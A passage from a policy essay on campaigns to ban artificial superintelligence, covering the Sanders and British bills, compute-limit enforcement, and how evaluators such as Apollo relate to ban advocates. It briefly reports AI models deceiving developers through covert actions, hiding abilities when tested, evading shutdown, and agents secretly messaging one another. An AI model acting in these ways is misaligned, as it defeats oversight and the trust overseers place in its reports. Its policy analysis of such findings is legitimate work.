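It is unclear whether ControlAI had any part in the Sanders bill. It has drafted its own American bill, and it said in September that it was working with legislators abroad on bans like the British one. Miotti also welcomed the Sanders bill in a post on LessWrong. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, credits no outside group. ControlAI can fairly claim authorship of the British bill, but without better evidence, the Sanders bill shouldn't count among its results.

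### Whether a ban would hold

The usual objection to a ban is that if America stops and China doesn't, China will win the race to superintelligence. President Trump made this objection that September, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

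Miotti replies that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower every government. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the same argument. It persuades only leaders who believe nobody could control superintelligence, because those who expect whoever builds it first to control it have good reason to stay out of a treaty, or to sign one and cheat. Whether rivals would join therefore depends partly on what they think about alignment, and evidence that models deceive their developers could matter as much in Beijing as it does in Washington.

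Miotti also relies on leverage, since America's allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. The Sanders bill would make export controls part of American policy for preventing superintelligence abroad. Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". If that is true, the country could pause at least briefly without giving up its lead. The risk to that lead could grow much larger if the pause lasted for years and China kept working.

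Agreements short of a ban might be easier to reach. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would give the United States and China some practice in checking on each other. Sobel wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

#### What counts as superintelligence

ControlAI and its allies don't yet agree on a definition. The British bill covers a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. For NC12, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* bases its definition on whether a system can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Sanders and Casar include a comparison with human ability, which the British definitions leave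 out.

The American wording may be too broad. Existing models match people at a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it might be unclear whether a company's current product was illegal. The ban on anything able to deceive humans is broader still if a court reads it literally. Apollo and OpenAI found covert actions in models from three companies in 2025, so the ban could cover software that millions of people were already using. The new department would presumably have to decide how much deception to allow.

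The British wording and Miotti's own description of superintelligence have the opposite fault, because a prosecutor might not be able to prove that a system fits them until it is too late. A model that recognised it was being tested might hide the abilities that would make it illegal.

Lawmakers can avoid some of this by regulating something they can measure, such as the computing used in training. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is precise, and before training starts, a company knows roughly how many operations it will use. But computing is only a proxy for danger. As methods improve, developers will be able to build more capable models with the same number of operations, so somebody would have to keep lowering the limit.

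#### What an inspector could see

A low limit is harder to enforce. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, roughly what an Nvidia H100 from 2022 can manage. With 10,000 of them, the time needed to reach the limit is:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With cooling and other equipment, those chips might draw around 14 megawatts, about a seventieth of what a one-gigawatt site draws. So the satellite images that Miotti recommends could reveal the giant projects but miss a month-long training run in an ordinary data centre. Newer chips would make the run smaller or faster.

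The campaigners can reasonably reply that a project to build superintelligence would probably need far more computing than this, and that regulators could also track chip sales. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or serving a legal one to customers. Inspectors would have to go inside and examine what it was running, which is close to what embedded evaluators are now trying to do.

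#### Whether asking for a ban costs anything

Some people who share the campaigners' worry think a ban is the wrong thing to ask for now. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Congress may use up its limited time on a bill that can't pass. A sweeping bill could also make moderate rules look like a first step towards shutting down the industry.

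So far there is only modest evidence for this worry. Steinhauser's group and ControlAI disagree about a ban, but both back the Kill Switch Act, a smaller measure. ControlAI also worked on NC12 before it had a British bill to promote.

Dropping the demand for a ban wouldn't satisfy some critics, who fiercely oppose more moderate rules too. In 2025, a year before the Sanders bill, a Senate bill proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI. Reason (2025) reported that it would have let the energy secretary demand a model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Companies that deployed a model without complying would have faced fines of $1 million a day. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

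The choice will become harder if a compromise comes close to passing. Campaigners would then have to decide whether to accept a law that left companies free to build superintelligence. If they helped defeat it and no ban followed, the critics would have been right.

### What the next Congress may consider

The Sanders bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats then won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs, but to a friendlier Congress. At least one other member called for a ban on artificial superintelligence after the election, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, had called in October for a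 ban that would also cover self-improving AI systems.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI had decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had still become much more likely. Trump would have to sign any such bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. He opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so a ban looks very unlikely to become American law before he leaves office in January 2029. Hobbhahn forecasts that companies will have automated their research by then.

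The companies' money achieved less than campaigners had feared. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who supports compulsory audits. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman also withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. Funds that favour AI safety were also spending millions, and Anthropic was backing one of them.

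Companies can also try to write the rules themselves. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

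That test would be very hard to meet with the evidence Apollo usually produces. A finding that a model deceives its testers more often than the previous version is worrying, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent. The draft also wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence, which would make it easier for new ones to start up but could let developers pick lenient ones, as Apollo warned in 2023.

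Other proposals would give evaluators a clearer role. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, includes a legal category of "independent verification organization" in its rules for frontier developers. Congress seems much more likely to pass a law like this than a ban in the next two years. It might give Apollo the compulsory access it once hoped for without meeting ControlAI's main demand.

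### How the two bets affect each other

Campaigners already rely on evidence from people who study the models. The MP Ben Lake, for example, cited the Apollo experiments in his speech. To justify the American ban, Sanders's office quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had secretly sent one another, including "We should obey collective". It attributed the discovery only to "investigators", but OpenAI had let METR and other outsiders examine the break-in that summer. A week after Sanders introduced his bill, Hobbhahn himself warned a Senate subcommittee about scheming.

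Evaluators would also be useful to a government that passed a ban. The campaigners' own bills would be difficult to enforce without evaluation, though they may call it a distraction. Under the Sanders bill, the new department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of abilities such as evading a shutdown command. It would need people who could find those abilities in a model that was trying to hide them, and Apollo is one of few organisations with much experience of this. The bill would also open far more of a company to inspection than OpenAI's pilot does.

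Some people support both approaches. Daniel Kokotajlo sits on Apollo's board and helped publicise ControlAI's Canadian campaign when it launched. The Sanders bill also has supporters inside the companies. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Leahy wanted to separate people who would stop superintelligence from people who would work at a lab, but Cerón Uribe and Scholz belong to both groups.

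It is harder to tell whether campaigning has won evaluators any access. Lieu and his co-sponsors introduced the Kill Switch Act in July, Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, and Sobel introduced his on 8 September. Four days later, Amodei and Altman made their pledges on outside evaluation. The bills may have prompted the pledges. Companies threatened with a ban have a reason to offer something milder, and OpenAI has since used its work with evaluators to argue against government oversight. But the timing is weak evidence, because the break-in and the revolt among OpenAI's staff could explain both the bills and the pledges.

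California offers a clearer example of political pressure helping evaluators. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. An evaluator with a legal right to inspect a company doesn't depend on its goodwill. But this was ordinary regulation, and it has no obvious connection to ControlAI's campaign for a ban.

Campaigning could also make developers less willing to give evaluators access, because a developer may not want to admit someone whose findings will be used to argue for criminalizing its work. There is little sign of this so far. In the December dispute, OpenAI's Mark Chen complained about Apollo's public criticism of the pilot, not about anyone's campaign for a ban. OpenAI had agreed to the pilot in November, five months after the Canadian launch, while Kokotajlo was on Apollo's board.
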